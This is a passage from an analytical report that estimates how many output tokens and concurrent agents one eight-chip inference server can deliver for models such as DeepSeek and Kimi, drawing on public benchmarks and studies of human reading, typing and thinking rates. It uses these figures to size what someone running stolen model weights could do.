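A small batch lowers output much further. In *NVIDIA H20 (8x)* (2025), the vendor Haimaker tested DeepSeek-V3.1, which is the same size as R1, on one server with eight H20s. The best run produced 865 output tokens per second, or 75 million a day, from 64 simultaneous requests with 128 tokens of input and 512 of output. Each user received about 13 tokens per second. This result reflects the small load more than the chip's capability.

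### Fixed prompts on current hardware

The InferenceX benchmark makes chips and models easier to compare, because the runs used here all have prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Its rates count both, so only a ninth of each figure is output. For an eight-chip node, the conversion is:

output tokens per day = rate per chip × 8 ÷ 9 × 86,400

Daily input is eight times daily output. The table applies this to runs where each user received 50 tokens per second, and the last column gives the output at 30 tokens per second. The R1 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B200* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, and the V4 Pro figures come from its *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200*.

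| Model and chip | Total tokens/s per chip at 50 per user | Input per node per day | Output per node per day | Output per day at 30 per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, H200 | 982 | 0.60 billion | 75 million | 107 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, B200 | 1,599 | 0.98 billion | 123 million | 167 million |
| Kimi K2.6, MI355X | 2,831 | 1.74 billion | 217 million | not listed |
| Kimi K2.6, B300 | 3,504 | 2.15 billion | 269 million | 389 million |
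| DeepSeek R1, B200 | 4,610 | 2.83 billion | 354 million | 522 million |

A node with current chips generates roughly 120 to 350 million tokens a day at 50 tokens per second per user, while processing one to three billion input tokens. The H200 is well below that range. It generated less than a quarter as many tokens as the B200 when both ran R1, partly because it ran the model at 8-bit precision instead of 4-bit.

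On the same chip, V4 Pro produced about a third as many tokens as R1. It has only a third more active parameters, but its weights take up 2.4 times as much memory at 4 bits, which matters more at moderate batch sizes. The software for R1 has also had longer to mature. The gap may narrow, since a new model's speed can change quickly. According to SemiAnalysis' *deepseekv4 16t day 0 to day 43 performance*, DeepSeek V4 barely worked on AMD's chips at first, but AMD's engineers made it run more than 100 times faster within 26 days of its release.

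Lowering the speed for each user from 50 to 30 tokens per second raises the node's daily output by 36% to 47%. Raising it to 150 cuts output sharply. At that speed, SemiAnalysis measured 435 total tokens per second per chip for Kimi K2.6 on the B300, which works out to 33 million output tokens a day for the node.

The newest runs behind the R1, V4 Pro and B300 figures date from May to August 2026. Later results mostly concern agents. Nvidia (2026) reported November results for Kimi K3 on rack systems. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* ranks chips on recorded coding tasks, and its figure of 6,083 tokens per second per B300 includes a lot of cached input. Neither set of results can be added to the table, because the mix of tokens is too different.

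### Rates that do not describe one node

Multiplying a per-chip rate by eight gives the output of one server only if the test ran on one server. Many InferenceX runs used several servers, and the best results on a page often come from those runs.

SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200* gives a peak of 16,602 total tokens per second per chip, while the peak for the newer and faster B300 is 10,053. The B200's peak is higher because its runs include multi-server set-ups, and the B300 page lists none. For eight chips, the B200 peak would correspond to 1.3 billion output tokens a day. The four-chip B200 test in the previous section, with 64 requests, reached 3,879 total tokens per second per chip, which corresponds to about 300 million output tokens a day for eight chips.

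V4 Pro on the B200 has the same problem in a different form. Its rate falls from 2,178 total tokens per second per chip at 30 tokens per second per user to 1,599 at 50, as expected, but then rises to 2,742 at 75. A single set-up cannot produce more in total when it serves each user faster. The best result at 75 comes from a different program that uses Dynamo, Nvidia's software for spreading a service across servers. The table above uses the figure from before the switch. The same page gives a peak of 59,288 tokens per second per chip, 27 times the rate at 30 per user, so the peak cannot be used to estimate what an isolated server can do.

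The Kimi K2.6 rate for the B200 at 50 tokens per second per user also used Dynamo. SemiAnalysis lists it at 3,449, almost the same as the B300's, and the table leaves it out for that reason.

When a source gives the number of requests, its chip count can be checked. Multiplying the requests by the per-user speed gives a rough total output rate, which should be close to the output per chip times the number of chips. Nvidia's published data file of InferenceX runs lists R1 on the B300 at 15,868 total tokens per second per chip, with 2,198 requests at 26 tokens per second each. Those requests add up to as many as 57,000 output tokens per second, but eight chips at the listed rate would produce 14,100 output tokens per second. The test probably used about 30 chips, even though the file has an "8" in the column for how many chips share the model.

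### DeepSeek V4 Pro on old and new servers

The same file covers V4 Pro on a single server from light to heavy loads. The runs date from May 2026 and all used speculative decoding. The H200 runs are labeled 8-bit, but a full 8-bit copy of the model would not fit on eight H200s, so the expert weights were probably in a 4-bit format. In the first two B300 rows, each copy of the model ran on four chips, so the daily figures for those rows assume two copies per server.

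| Server | Requests at once | Output tokens/s per user | Input per day | Output per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H200s | 4 | 61 | 138 million | 17 million |
| Eight H200s | 16 | 23 | 231 million | 29 million |
| Eight H200s | 64 | 10 | 415 million | 52 million |
| Eight H200s | 256 | 7 | 810 million | 101 million |
| Eight B300s | 2 × 16 | 54 | 1.10 billion | 137 million |
| Eight B300s | 2 × 64 | 32 | 2.46 billion | 308 million |
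| Eight B300s | 512 | 13 | 4.01 billion | 501 million |
| Eight B300s | 1,024 | 7 | 4.68 billion | 585 million |

An H200 server running this model is poorly suited to people who are waiting for answers. It can write 100 million tokens a day only if each request slows to 7 tokens, or about five words, per second. The B300 server produced almost six times as much at that speed. A thief with older chips would probably accept that speed for overnight work.

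The per-user speed also overstates how fast the service is. SemiAnalysis defines it as the inverse of the time per output token, which excludes the wait for the first token. With 256 requests, the H200 server's output works out to 4.6 tokens per second per request, compared with the listed 6.9. A request for 1,000 tokens therefore took close to four minutes, including more than a minute before the first token appeared.

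In some of these runs, prompt length affects output even more than the chip does. With prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens each, the B300 server handled 2,048 requests at once and wrote 1.95 billion tokens a day, more than three times its best result with 8,000-token prompts. For R1 on GB300 racks, output per chip fell from about 2,000 tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts to 265 with prompts of 128,000 tokens and answers of 8,000. The file gives no counting rule for the long-prompt runs, but the figure of 265 fits the number of requests and their speed only if it counts output tokens alone.

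### MLPerf

MLPerf is an industry benchmark in which companies submit results for their own systems under common rules. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reported the latest round of MLPerf's main inference test in September 2026. Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists a result that the cloud company CoreWeave submitted for DeepSeek R1 running on a single server with eight B200s. The server processed 58,913 tokens per second in the offline test, where all questions are available at the start, and 56,121 in the server test, where questions arrive over time. These rates equal 5.1 and 4.8 billion tokens a day.

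That is about 14 times the InferenceX output for the same model and chip at 50 tokens per second per user. MLPerf counts only generated tokens, and its R1 questions are short compared with the answers, so the node spends little time on prefill. MLPerf's speed requirement is also looser, since the server test allows 80 milliseconds per output token, or 12.5 tokens per second per user, and the offline test has no limit. The Nvidia data file supports this explanation. With 1,000-token prompts, it lists R1 on the B300 at about 6,900 output tokens per second per chip, close to the 7,400 in the MLPerf offline test, although the B300 run probably used several servers.

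The MLPerf figure of five billion tokens per day was measured under rules that require the model to keep at least 99% of its 16-bit accuracy. It applies to work that is nearly all writing, such as solving self-contained exam problems with long chains of reasoning. An analyst's work involves much more reading, so converting this figure into a number of workers would give a result many times too high for most office tasks.

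Earlier rounds show how the same test changes with the chip and the software.

| Eight-chip server | Round | Offline, tokens per day | Server, tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | v5.1, September 2025 | 0.87 billion | 0.38 billion |
| B200 | v6.0, March 2026 | 5.06 billion | 4.47 billion |
| B200 | v6.1, September 2026 | 5.09 billion | 4.85 billion |
| B300 | v6.0, March 2026 | 5.99 billion | 5.22 billion |

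The H200 figures are Nvidia's own, and MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, did not verify them. The two v6.0 rows come from *MLPerf® Inference v6.0*, in which the cloud company Nebius describes its own submissions. The B200's offline result rose by less than 1% between March and September, and its server result by 9%. HardverFokusz.hu mentions software gains of up to 1.6 times for Nvidia over the same period, so R1's improvement on this server was far below the maximum. Someone setting up a B200 node for an established model can expect only modest gains from waiting for better software.

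Nvidia's table for the latest round has an R1 result for sixteen B300s in two servers, but none for eight. Halving that result gives nearly the same offline rate as Nebius' single server, but a server-test rate 26% lower. Dividing a multi-server result can therefore underestimate a single server's output as well as overestimate it.

Nebius' results also show that a rack's advantage over a single server can be small. In the offline test, its 72-chip GB300 rack produced 9,360 tokens per second per chip, 8% more than the 8,665 per chip from an eight-chip B300 server. R1 fits on eight B300s with plenty of room left for requests, and questions this short need little cache. The rack's threefold advantage in the previous section came from a larger model with 8,000-token prompts.

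### Low, middle and high cases

The three cases below each use a single server and assume eight tokens of fresh input for each output token. The low case is V4 Pro on eight H200s, handling 256 requests at once. The middle case is Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s at 50 tokens per second per user. The high case is the same model and server at its peak rate, where each user receives fewer than 30 tokens per second.

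| Case | Input per day, full load | Output per day, full load | Output at 82% use | Output in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 million | 100 million | 82 million | 33 million |
| Middle | 2.2 billion | 270 million | 220 million | 90 million |
| High | 6.2 billion | 770 million | 630 million | 260 million |

DeepSeek's 741 million output tokens per node per day is close to the high case. Its chips were older, but it had a large cluster, shorter requests and a cache that supplied more than half of the input. The MLPerf results are far above the high case because they involve so few input tokens to process.

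A stolen copy of a leading closed model might produce less than the low case, even on good hardware, if those models are as large as Kimi K3 or larger. K3 has twice as many active parameters as V4 Pro, and Umans measured 552 output tokens per second from it on one B300 node, or only 48 million a day.

The last two columns show the effect of idle hours. The 82% is the ratio of DeepSeek's average to its peak number of nodes, and is roughly the share of full output a node would produce if it had to be ready for the busiest hour of a public service. A node that runs only during its owners' office hours loses two thirds of its output. The input falls in the same proportion.

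A node's output falls proportionally less than its load, because the remaining requests run faster. On the H200 server, halving the number of requests from 256 to 128 cut V4 Pro's output by only 20%. With 16 requests, a sixteenth of the full load, the server produced 28% of its maximum. At very light loads, though, much of the node's capacity is wasted. Lambda ran Kimi K3 on two B200 nodes with only 32 requests at once, each with about 8,200 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. Its timings imply about 300 output tokens per second across both nodes, or 13 million a day for each. Avoiding this waste requires a queue of several hundred tasks that can run in parallel, which is easier to arrange for a large set of documents than for one long investigation.

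## How many agents a node can run at once

A node needs to run several hundred tasks in parallel to reach its full output, but it may not have enough memory for several hundred agents. A chat request needs space in the KV cache only until it is answered, whereas an agent runs for tens or hundreds of turns, and its growing history should stay in the cache between them.

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) measured input and output lengths in recordings of SemiAnalysis staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. That is about 320 input tokens for each output token, compared with eight in the fixed-prompt tests. Nearly all of the input is text from earlier in the session. If the cache holds 95% of the input, the node has to run only about 7,000 tokens through prefill. If the cache has lost the session, the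 node has to process all 142,000, twenty times as many.

The median pause between turns, mostly for running a tool, was 3.84 seconds. During the pause, the chips can compute for other agents, but the waiting agent's cache still takes up the chips' memory. Serving software can move some of that cache to the server's ordinary memory (DRAM), which is larger but slower. In one test of AMD's software, reloading the cache for a 32,000-token history from DRAM took about 0.32 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds to recompute it.

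### AA-AgentPerf

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and hardware, launched AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that measures how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. According to the firm's *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the benchmark replays real sessions of up to 200 turns in which agents fixed issues in public code repositories. Inputs range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of about 27,000, and the firm's *AA-AgentPerf* puts the median output at about 150 tokens. The test replaces each tool call with a pause, typically one second and never more than five.

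The original version set three service levels for DeepSeek V4 Pro: 20, 60 and 180 output tokens per second for each agent, with the first token arriving within 10, 5 and 3 seconds respectively. Three quarters of requests had to reach the target speed, and 95% had to meet the first-token limit. At each level, the test doubled the number of agents until the system missed a target, then narrowed the range to find the largest number that passed.

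Nvidia reported 1.4 agents per H200 chip and 57.5 per GB300. At that rate, an eight-chip H200 server could run about 11 agents at once. Eight GB300s would account for 460, but only as part of a 72-chip rack. These results are for the lowest speed level, which Nvidia gives as 30 tokens per second. It describes the three levels as 30, 100 and 300 instead of 20, 60 and 180.

The H200 figure fits the fixed-prompt results for the same model, where the speed per user fell below 30 tokens per second somewhere between 4 and 16 requests. But it may understate what the server can do. Artificial Analysis built the H200 and MI355X set-ups and warned that these chips might have more room for improvement, whereas Nvidia tuned the GB300 set-up itself.

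Callahan (2026), in *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark*, gives 3,551 agents per megawatt for the MI355X at 20 tokens per second. If each chip draws about a kilowatt, an eight-chip server would run about 28 agents. Callahan's figure is second-hand and dates from the early months of V4 Pro software on AMD chips, so it is a weak guide to what the server can do now.

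In its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, Artificial Analysis has since replaced the search for a maximum with a curve of total throughput against the speed of each request, measured at fixed numbers of agents. The throughput figure includes cached input, so it can't be compared with the fixed-prompt rates. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* also labels some set-ups for the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash "B300 x8", although they run on only two of the server's eight chips. The server could run four copies of the model this way, so the result for one copy would understate its capacity.

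### AgentX

SemiAnalysis' AgentX test, part of InferenceX, uses much longer histories. Quilici and colleagues collected more than 8,000 sessions, which had cost over $3 million in tokens, and released 393 of them for the benchmark. To protect privacy, they removed the text and kept the length of each request, the timing, and which parts of the input repeated earlier text. The replay uses synthetic code in place of the removed text. Speculative decoding would behave unnaturally on synthetic code, so the test fixes the number of accepted guesses at the level measured on a separate set of agentic coding tasks.

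SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* defines load as the number of live sessions. A session and any subagents it starts count as one agent, so a node may be handling more requests than sessions. About 44% of the recorded sessions used subagents, typically four each, and a typical subagent ran for a little over two minutes. Counting every subagent separately would give a higher number of agents for the same server.

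SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* compares two servers running V4 Pro, each with 3 TB of DRAM for overflow.

| | Eight B200s | Eight B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions at once | 196 | 384 |
| Tokens that fit in the chips' own cache | 22 million | 43 million |
| Input found in the chips' cache | 73% | 91% |
| Input found in DRAM | nearly 20% | 1.4% |

A B300 server has room for twice as many cached tokens as a B200 server, though its chips have only about 50% more memory. The weights take up about 800 GB on either server, so all the extra memory is available to agents. Both servers have room for about 112,000 tokens per agent. The memory left after loading the weights comes to roughly 3.3 to 3.5 GB per agent.

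By that measure, an H200 server has enough memory for nearly 100 such sessions. Artificial Analysis found that it could serve only about 11, even though the sessions it tested were much shorter, so speed limited the number of sessions more than memory did in that test. On AgentX, the H200 handled V4 Pro well with few sessions. With more, it relied heavily on DRAM and the delays became unreasonable, according to SemiAnalysis.

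The counts of 196 and 384 are loads that SemiAnalysis chose to test. Neither server had to meet a speed target. Both could hold more sessions by moving more of the cache to DRAM, but waits would be longer.

### How speed changes the number of agents

At 80 tokens per second per user, V4 Pro on the B300 processed 63,313 tokens per second per chip with about 236 sessions, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T*. At 151 tokens per second per user, throughput fell to 11,971 tokens per second per chip, with about seven sessions. An operator who wants agents to write nearly twice as fast can therefore run far fewer of them at once.

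Exactly where that drop occurs is uncertain. The figures at 80 and 151 are interpolated between test runs, and SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* gives only 11,247 tokens per second per chip at 75 tokens per second per user. It gives 71,955 per chip at 50 and 87,616 at 30, so the high rates are better established at lower speeds.

SemiAnalysis does not give the number of chips behind the 63,313 figure, but it was probably eight. V4 Pro fits on four B300s, but their own memory would hold only about 80 sessions of this length, far fewer than 236. A run across several servers is less likely, because the best results at 30 and 50 tokens per second came from ordinary vLLM rather than the Dynamo version for larger systems. The seven sessions at 151 tokens per second would fit easily on four chips. If that run used four, a full server could run about 14 such sessions.

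The MI355X did as well as the B300 on this test. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* lists it at 75,262 tokens per second per chip at 66 tokens per second per user. The two chips have the same amount of memory, so an MI355X server can probably run about as many agents as a B300 server, and many more than the 28 that Callahan's figure implies. Software probably explains much of that gap. Quilici and colleagues describe a fault in AMD's serving program that made it discard nine out of ten usable cache matches for V4 Pro. Fixing the fault raised the share of input served from the cache from 5.6% to 96% with 48 sessions.

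Each Kimi K3 agent needs a much larger share of a server than a V4 Pro agent. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives 6,083 tokens per second per chip at 50 tokens per second per user, about a twelfth of V4 Pro's rate. K3's weights do not fit on four B300s, and its runs also used ordinary vLLM, so this result probably comes from one full server as well.

Cache space explains the twelvefold difference better than computation does, since K3 has only about twice as many active parameters as V4 Pro. In the earlier SemiAnalysis test, K3 left room for 3.25 million cached tokens on eight B300s, about a thirteenth of V4 Pro's 43 million. At 112,000 tokens per session, K3's cache has room for 29 agents. The practical limit may be lower, since throughput in that test stopped rising after eight concurrent requests.

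These results give the following numbers of agents for one server.

| Eight-chip server and model | Output tokens/s per agent | Agents at once | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, V4 Pro | 30 | about 11 | AA-AgentPerf, shorter sessions |
| B200, V4 Pro | no target | 196 | AgentX |
| B300, V4 Pro | no target | 384 | AgentX |
| B300, V4 Pro | 80 | about 236 | AgentX, probably eight chips |
| B300, V4 Pro | 151 | 7 to 14 | AgentX, four or eight chips |
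| B300, Kimi K3 | no target | 8 to 29 | cache space and an earlier test |

If the leading closed models are as large as K3, someone who stole their weights could run perhaps a couple of dozen agents with long histories on one B300 server, not hundreds. Limiting each agent's history to about 27,000 tokens, the mean input in AA-AgentPerf, would leave cache space for roughly four times as many agents, though each would then receive fewer tokens per second.

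### Why cached input inflates the total

At 63,313 tokens per second per chip, eight B300s would process 44 billion tokens a day. The fixed-prompt results for V4 Pro on the same kind of server were 1.2 to 5.3 billion tokens a day, counting input and output. Most of the difference comes from cached input, which AgentX counts again at every turn.

To compare the two tests, we need to know the ratio of the agents' output to their input. In the V4 Pro runs on AgentX, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, or about 0.5%. In a different set of tests by Artificial Analysis, V4 Pro used 13 billion input tokens and 119 million output tokens, or 0.9%. The table uses these two percentages as a range. The table's fixed-prompt figure for the MI355X comes from SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*, which reports 2,256 tokens per second per chip in May 2026.

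| Eight chips running V4 Pro | Output tokens/s per user | All tokens per day | Output per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300, fixed prompts | 32 | 2.8 billion | 308 million |
| B300, AgentX | 30 | 61 billion | 280 to 560 million |
| MI355X, fixed prompts | 9 | 1.6 billion | 170 million |
| MI355X, AgentX | 66 | 52 billion | 240 to 480 million |

On the B300, the total is 22 times as high with agents as with fixed prompts, while the output ranges from about the same to twice as high. On the MI355X, the total is 33 times as high and the output is 1.4 to 2.8 times as high. Part of the increase in output comes from better software, because the fixed-prompt runs date from May and the agent runs are newer.

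The mistake becomes serious when someone converts tokens into workers. At 240,000 tokens per worker-day, the B300's 61 billion tokens would make one server equal to about 250,000 workers. Counting only its output tokens gives 1,200 to 2,300.

With the correction, the Kimi K3 results also roughly agree. At 6,083 tokens per second per chip, eight B300s process 4.2 billion tokens a day. If 0.5% to 0.9% of those are output, the server generates about 20 to 40 million output tokens a day, less than the 48 million that Umans measured on one B300 server with ordinary requests.

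### Agents running and workers replaced

An agent can be running without writing. The 236 V4 Pro sessions on eight B300s would together write about 2,400 to 4,600 tokens per second, or 10 to 20 per session. Each session could write at 80 tokens per second, so on average it would be writing only an eighth to a quarter of the time. It would spend the rest waiting for tools, for its turn on the chips, or for a simulated human reply.

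Adding agents to a crowded server mostly makes the queue longer, and waiting for the chips can take up much of an agent's day. Quilici and colleagues put the normal wait for a first token in production at 0.2 to 5 seconds for all but the slowest tenth of requests. In one AgentX test of V4 Pro, a scheduling change raised output by 141% but lengthened the median wait from 36.5 to 59 seconds. At 59 seconds a turn, an agent would wait more than three hours over 200 turns.

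Long tool calls, by contrast, let a node have more agents open than it could serve at once. An agent that starts a two-hour experiment needs almost no computing power until the results arrive, and its history can sit in DRAM or on disk. AgentX does not capture this well because it caps pauses at five minutes.

An agent can also work 24 hours a day and write faster than a person. At 10 to 20 tokens per second, each of the 236 sessions would write between 0.9 and 1.7 million tokens a day. Epoch AI's task-based rule equates one worker-day to between 800,000 and 8 million tokens, so each session would do the work of about 0.1 to 2 people. The whole server would do the work of about 25 to 500 people, before any discount for quality.

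## How much analysts, engineers and researchers read, write and think in a day

Epoch AI's equal-tokens rule sets a person's working day at 240,000 tokens, based on an assumed speed of thought. Most people could not read that much even if they read for eight hours without a break, and nobody types that much. A person usually finishes a few hundred or a few thousand tokens of text in a day. The number of workers a server matches therefore depends heavily on which human activity we count.

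### Reading

Reading speed is the best measured of these rates. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. Most adults read it at between 175 and 300. Fiction is slightly faster, at 260, because its words are shorter. Reading aloud averages 183 words per minute, based on 77 studies with 5,965 participants.

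A person reading at 238 words per minute gets through about 19,000 tokens in an hour and about 152,000 in eight unbroken hours. Across the usual range of reading speeds, the eight-hour total is 112,000 to 192,000 tokens. These are upper limits, since nobody reads steadily all working day.

Textbooks long gave a higher reading speed of 300 words per minute. Brysbaert attributes this figure partly to tests with short, easy passages. In one such test, students read 30-word paragraphs at primary-school level for less than two minutes and reached 309 words per minute. A ten-minute test of the same design with college-level paragraphs gave only 212. The reading that analysts and researchers do is more like the second test.

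Reading speed also depends on the reader's purpose. The psychologist Ronald Carver put the average at 138 words per minute for memorising a text, 200 for preparing for a multiple-choice test, 450 for skimming and 650 for scanning a page for particular words. Brysbaert doubts that readers have this many distinct speeds and finds evidence only for a difference between reading and scanning. Someone who scanned for eight hours at Carver's rate would pass over more than 400,000 tokens but take in few of them, so much more text can cross a worker's screen than the worker reads.

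### Typing, speaking and composing

People type several times more slowly than they read. *The speed of human thought lags far behind your internet connection* (The New York Times, 2024) describes a study in which people typed 51 words per minute on average and only a small fraction reached 120. Eight hours of typing would produce about 33,000 tokens at the average speed and about 77,000 at 120 words per minute.

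Composing new text is much slower than typing because the writer also has to decide what to say, check it and revise it. There is no good general figure for composing speed, since it depends on how much of the research and revision is counted. A 1,000-word memo takes about 20 minutes to type at the average speed. If the memo takes a whole day to write, the author averages about two words per minute, or 1,300 tokens in the day.

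People say far more than they write. *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?*, a personal web page that estimates the tokens in a software engineer's day, cites a study that pooled 22 samples with 2,197 participants. They wore devices that recorded short snippets of sound through the day. They spoke an average of 12,792 words a day, or about 17,000 tokens, including time outside work. The standard deviation was 9,154 words, so people varied widely.

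### Thinking in words

Epoch AI does not explain how the 380 words per minute behind its 240,000-token figure was measured. The rate may come from Steinhardt's forecast *What will GPT2030 look like?* (2023), which also compared models with people in words per minute, but this is unconfirmed.

Direct measurements of inner speech, or silently saying words to oneself, give a lower rate. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016) asked 20 young adults to time themselves saying the first sentence that came to mind, sometimes silently and sometimes aloud. Silent sentences were only slightly faster than spoken ones. *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?* converts the silent rate to about 260 words per minute. The sample was small, and self-timing is imprecise for sentences that last a few seconds.

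Experiments on comprehension also suggest that 380 words per minute is high. Carver presented 100-word passages at speeds from about 80 to 500 words per minute, and people took in the most information per minute at about 300, whether they were reading or listening. Someone who thought in full sentences at 380 words per minute would be forming them faster than the speed at which people take in the most information.

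The assumption that people think in words all day is even weaker. In one study, 30 people carried a beeper that went off ten times a day for three days, and reported what was in their minds just before each beep. According to The Psychologist, they reported inner speech at 23% of the beeps on average, but this does not mean that people talk to themselves 23% of the time. Some participants never reported it, and others reported it at 75% of the beeps. Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist who studies inner experience, told Popular Science that there is no definitive data on how often people think this way, and that nearly everyone wrongly believes they do it constantly.

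If we nevertheless use 23% as a rough share of the working day, the calculation is:

480 minutes × 23% × 260 words per minute ≈ 29,000 words, or 38,000 tokens

Epoch AI's figure is about six times as high. Most of the difference comes from the share of the day spent thinking in words, and less from the speed. Using the most talkative participants' share, 75%, would give about 125,000 tokens.

The lower figure may be an accurate count of words but still leave out most of the thinking. People also think in images and in feelings that they never put into words. Inner speech can be condensed, so that one word stands for a whole sentence. The 240,000 tokens could be read as an allowance for all this, but there is no established way to convert an image or a hunch into tokens.

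The table compares the rates so far, assuming eight hours without a pause.

| Activity | Words per minute | Tokens per hour | Tokens in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, average | 51 | 4,100 | 33,000 |
| Typing, fast | 120 | 9,600 | 77,000 |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 14,600 | 117,000 |
| Reading non-fiction silently | 238 | 19,000 | 152,000 |
| Inner speech in full sentences | 260 | 20,800 | 166,000 |
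| Epoch AI's speed of thought | 380 | 30,400 | 243,000 |

### Ten bits per second

Information theory lets us compare tasks in bits instead of words. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed almost a century of measurements and concluded that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. The senses take in roughly a billion bits per second, a hundred million times as much.

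Their method is to ask how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, and to ignore differences that do not matter to the task. For a typist, the choice of key counts but the force of the keystroke does not. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so a fast typist produces:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

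Other activities give figures of a similar size.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube and solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
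| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

The cube figure comes from a record-holder who took about 5.5 seconds to memorise one of 2^65 possible arrangements, which is 65 bits of information. Hand speed can't explain the limit there, because the record-holder was only looking at the cube.

Reading and speaking, the activities closest to office work, have rates three to four times the headline figure. Part of the gap may come from different ways of estimating the information in a word. The table's rates for listening and speaking differ by a factor of three, although listeners must keep up with speakers. At one bit per character, reading 238 words per minute would carry 20 bits per second, which is below the range in the table.

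On the same assumption, a token carries just under 4 bits, so 10 bits per second equals 77,000 tokens in eight hours. This matches the fast typist in the earlier table because it is the same calculation, so it is not independent support for a token count. Epoch AI's assumption of 380 words per minute would be about 32 bits per second, more than three times the 10 bits per second estimated here.

Neuroscientists disagree about how widely the limit applies. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept that it seems to hold for deliberate thought, but object that it leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which in their view occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei called the result for conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's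 *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Their objection matters a great deal for robots that must walk or handle objects, but much less for desk work.

Zheng and Meister also answer the objection that people absorb far more than they can report, arguing that such learning may involve surprisingly little information. Kittens raised among vertical stripes saw lines within a 40-degree range instead of the full 180, and their visual systems partly rewired, but learning the new range perfectly would take only about two bits. They also discuss a person who seemed to memorise patterns of 10,000 random dots at about 100 bits per second, but no later report has supported that result.

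The larger difficulty for office work is that the measure counts only the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate is the amount of uncertainty about the outcome that a person removes per second. Suppose an analyst spends a week deciding whether a military exercise is cover for an invasion. If both answers seemed equally likely at first, the conclusion carries one bit. The hypotheses the analyst considered and rejected do not count, although they were most of the work. The figure of ten bits per second is therefore some indication of how quickly people can act on information, but very little indication of how much their conclusions are worth.

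### What intelligence analysts do all day

About a fifth of the American intelligence agencies' roughly 100,000 employees were analysts, according to *Analysis in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2011), by Thomas Fingar, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council. Most analysts follow an assigned subject, which may be as broad as the Chinese Communist Party or as narrow as one terrorist leader's habits.

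Reading takes up a large part of the day, but analysts receive far more text than they can read. The National Academies' *The Work of the Intelligence Analyst* (2019) describes how they set up searches, filter the results and choose what to study closely. They often filter by title or subject heading, so they can miss an important report with a misleading title. Some read an important text several times and take notes, while others read it once. Fingar writes that many analysts feel overwhelmed because they still try to read everything, which has long been impossible.

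Analysts have to judge whether each item they keep is new, whether it is credible and whether it contradicts something else. They may also break a report into names, places and dates for a database. Much of the raw material is not text. Small Wars Journal's *Drowning In Data* (2026), by a former senior intelligence analyst, cites an estimate that a small fleet of drones can produce hundreds of terabytes of data a day.

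Analysts deliberately keep their written results short. According to the National Academies, a result may be a slide, a cable or a corrected coordinate on a map, and some policymakers want the main points on a single page. Analysts may also deliver results by phone. A formal report takes much more work than its length suggests. An analyst writing about North Korea's use of a new port in Oceania to evade sanctions, for example, would have to consult the analysts for both regions and specialists in imagery, military affairs, sanctions and port operations. Authors then have to document their sources and defend the text through several rounds of editing. Reviewers for the President's Daily Brief typically include a supervisor, the head of the office, a chief editor and a senior reviewer.

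Fingar says few analysts write for that brief or the other most prominent products more than a few times a year. Many spend most of their time on assigned work such as updating leaders' biographies or tracking foreign weapons. They also answer questions in meetings, warn officials about likely developments and advise colleagues on drafts.

A useful contribution may need very little text, as one of Fingar's examples shows. Officials were pleased that insurgents had not attacked a section of an Iraqi oil pipeline for more than six weeks after a new protection force began work. An intelligence analyst pointed out that the pipeline had not been operating, so there had probably been no reason to attack it. The remark would fit in about 30 tokens, but someone had to know that the pipeline was not operating and be in the room.

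There is no good public count of messages read or reports written per analyst. The National Academies' account includes none, and much of the work is secret, so an estimate has to start from assumed hours. An analyst who reads for three to five hours a day at the average speed would read 57,000 to 95,000 tokens. If a one-page report has 500 words, an analyst who finishes one a week writes about 130 tokens of final text per working day, and one who finishes a report every day writes about 670.

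### Engineers

A software engineer's day also involves more reading than writing. *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?* describes a day in which an engineer reads a bug report and an error trace, skims the source code, writes a fix, exchanges messages and responds to colleagues' comments on the change. The page assumes 4.7 hours of reading at 260 words per minute, which comes to 98,000 tokens. The hours are from a study of office workers in general, and the page describes the estimate as high for code and dense documentation.

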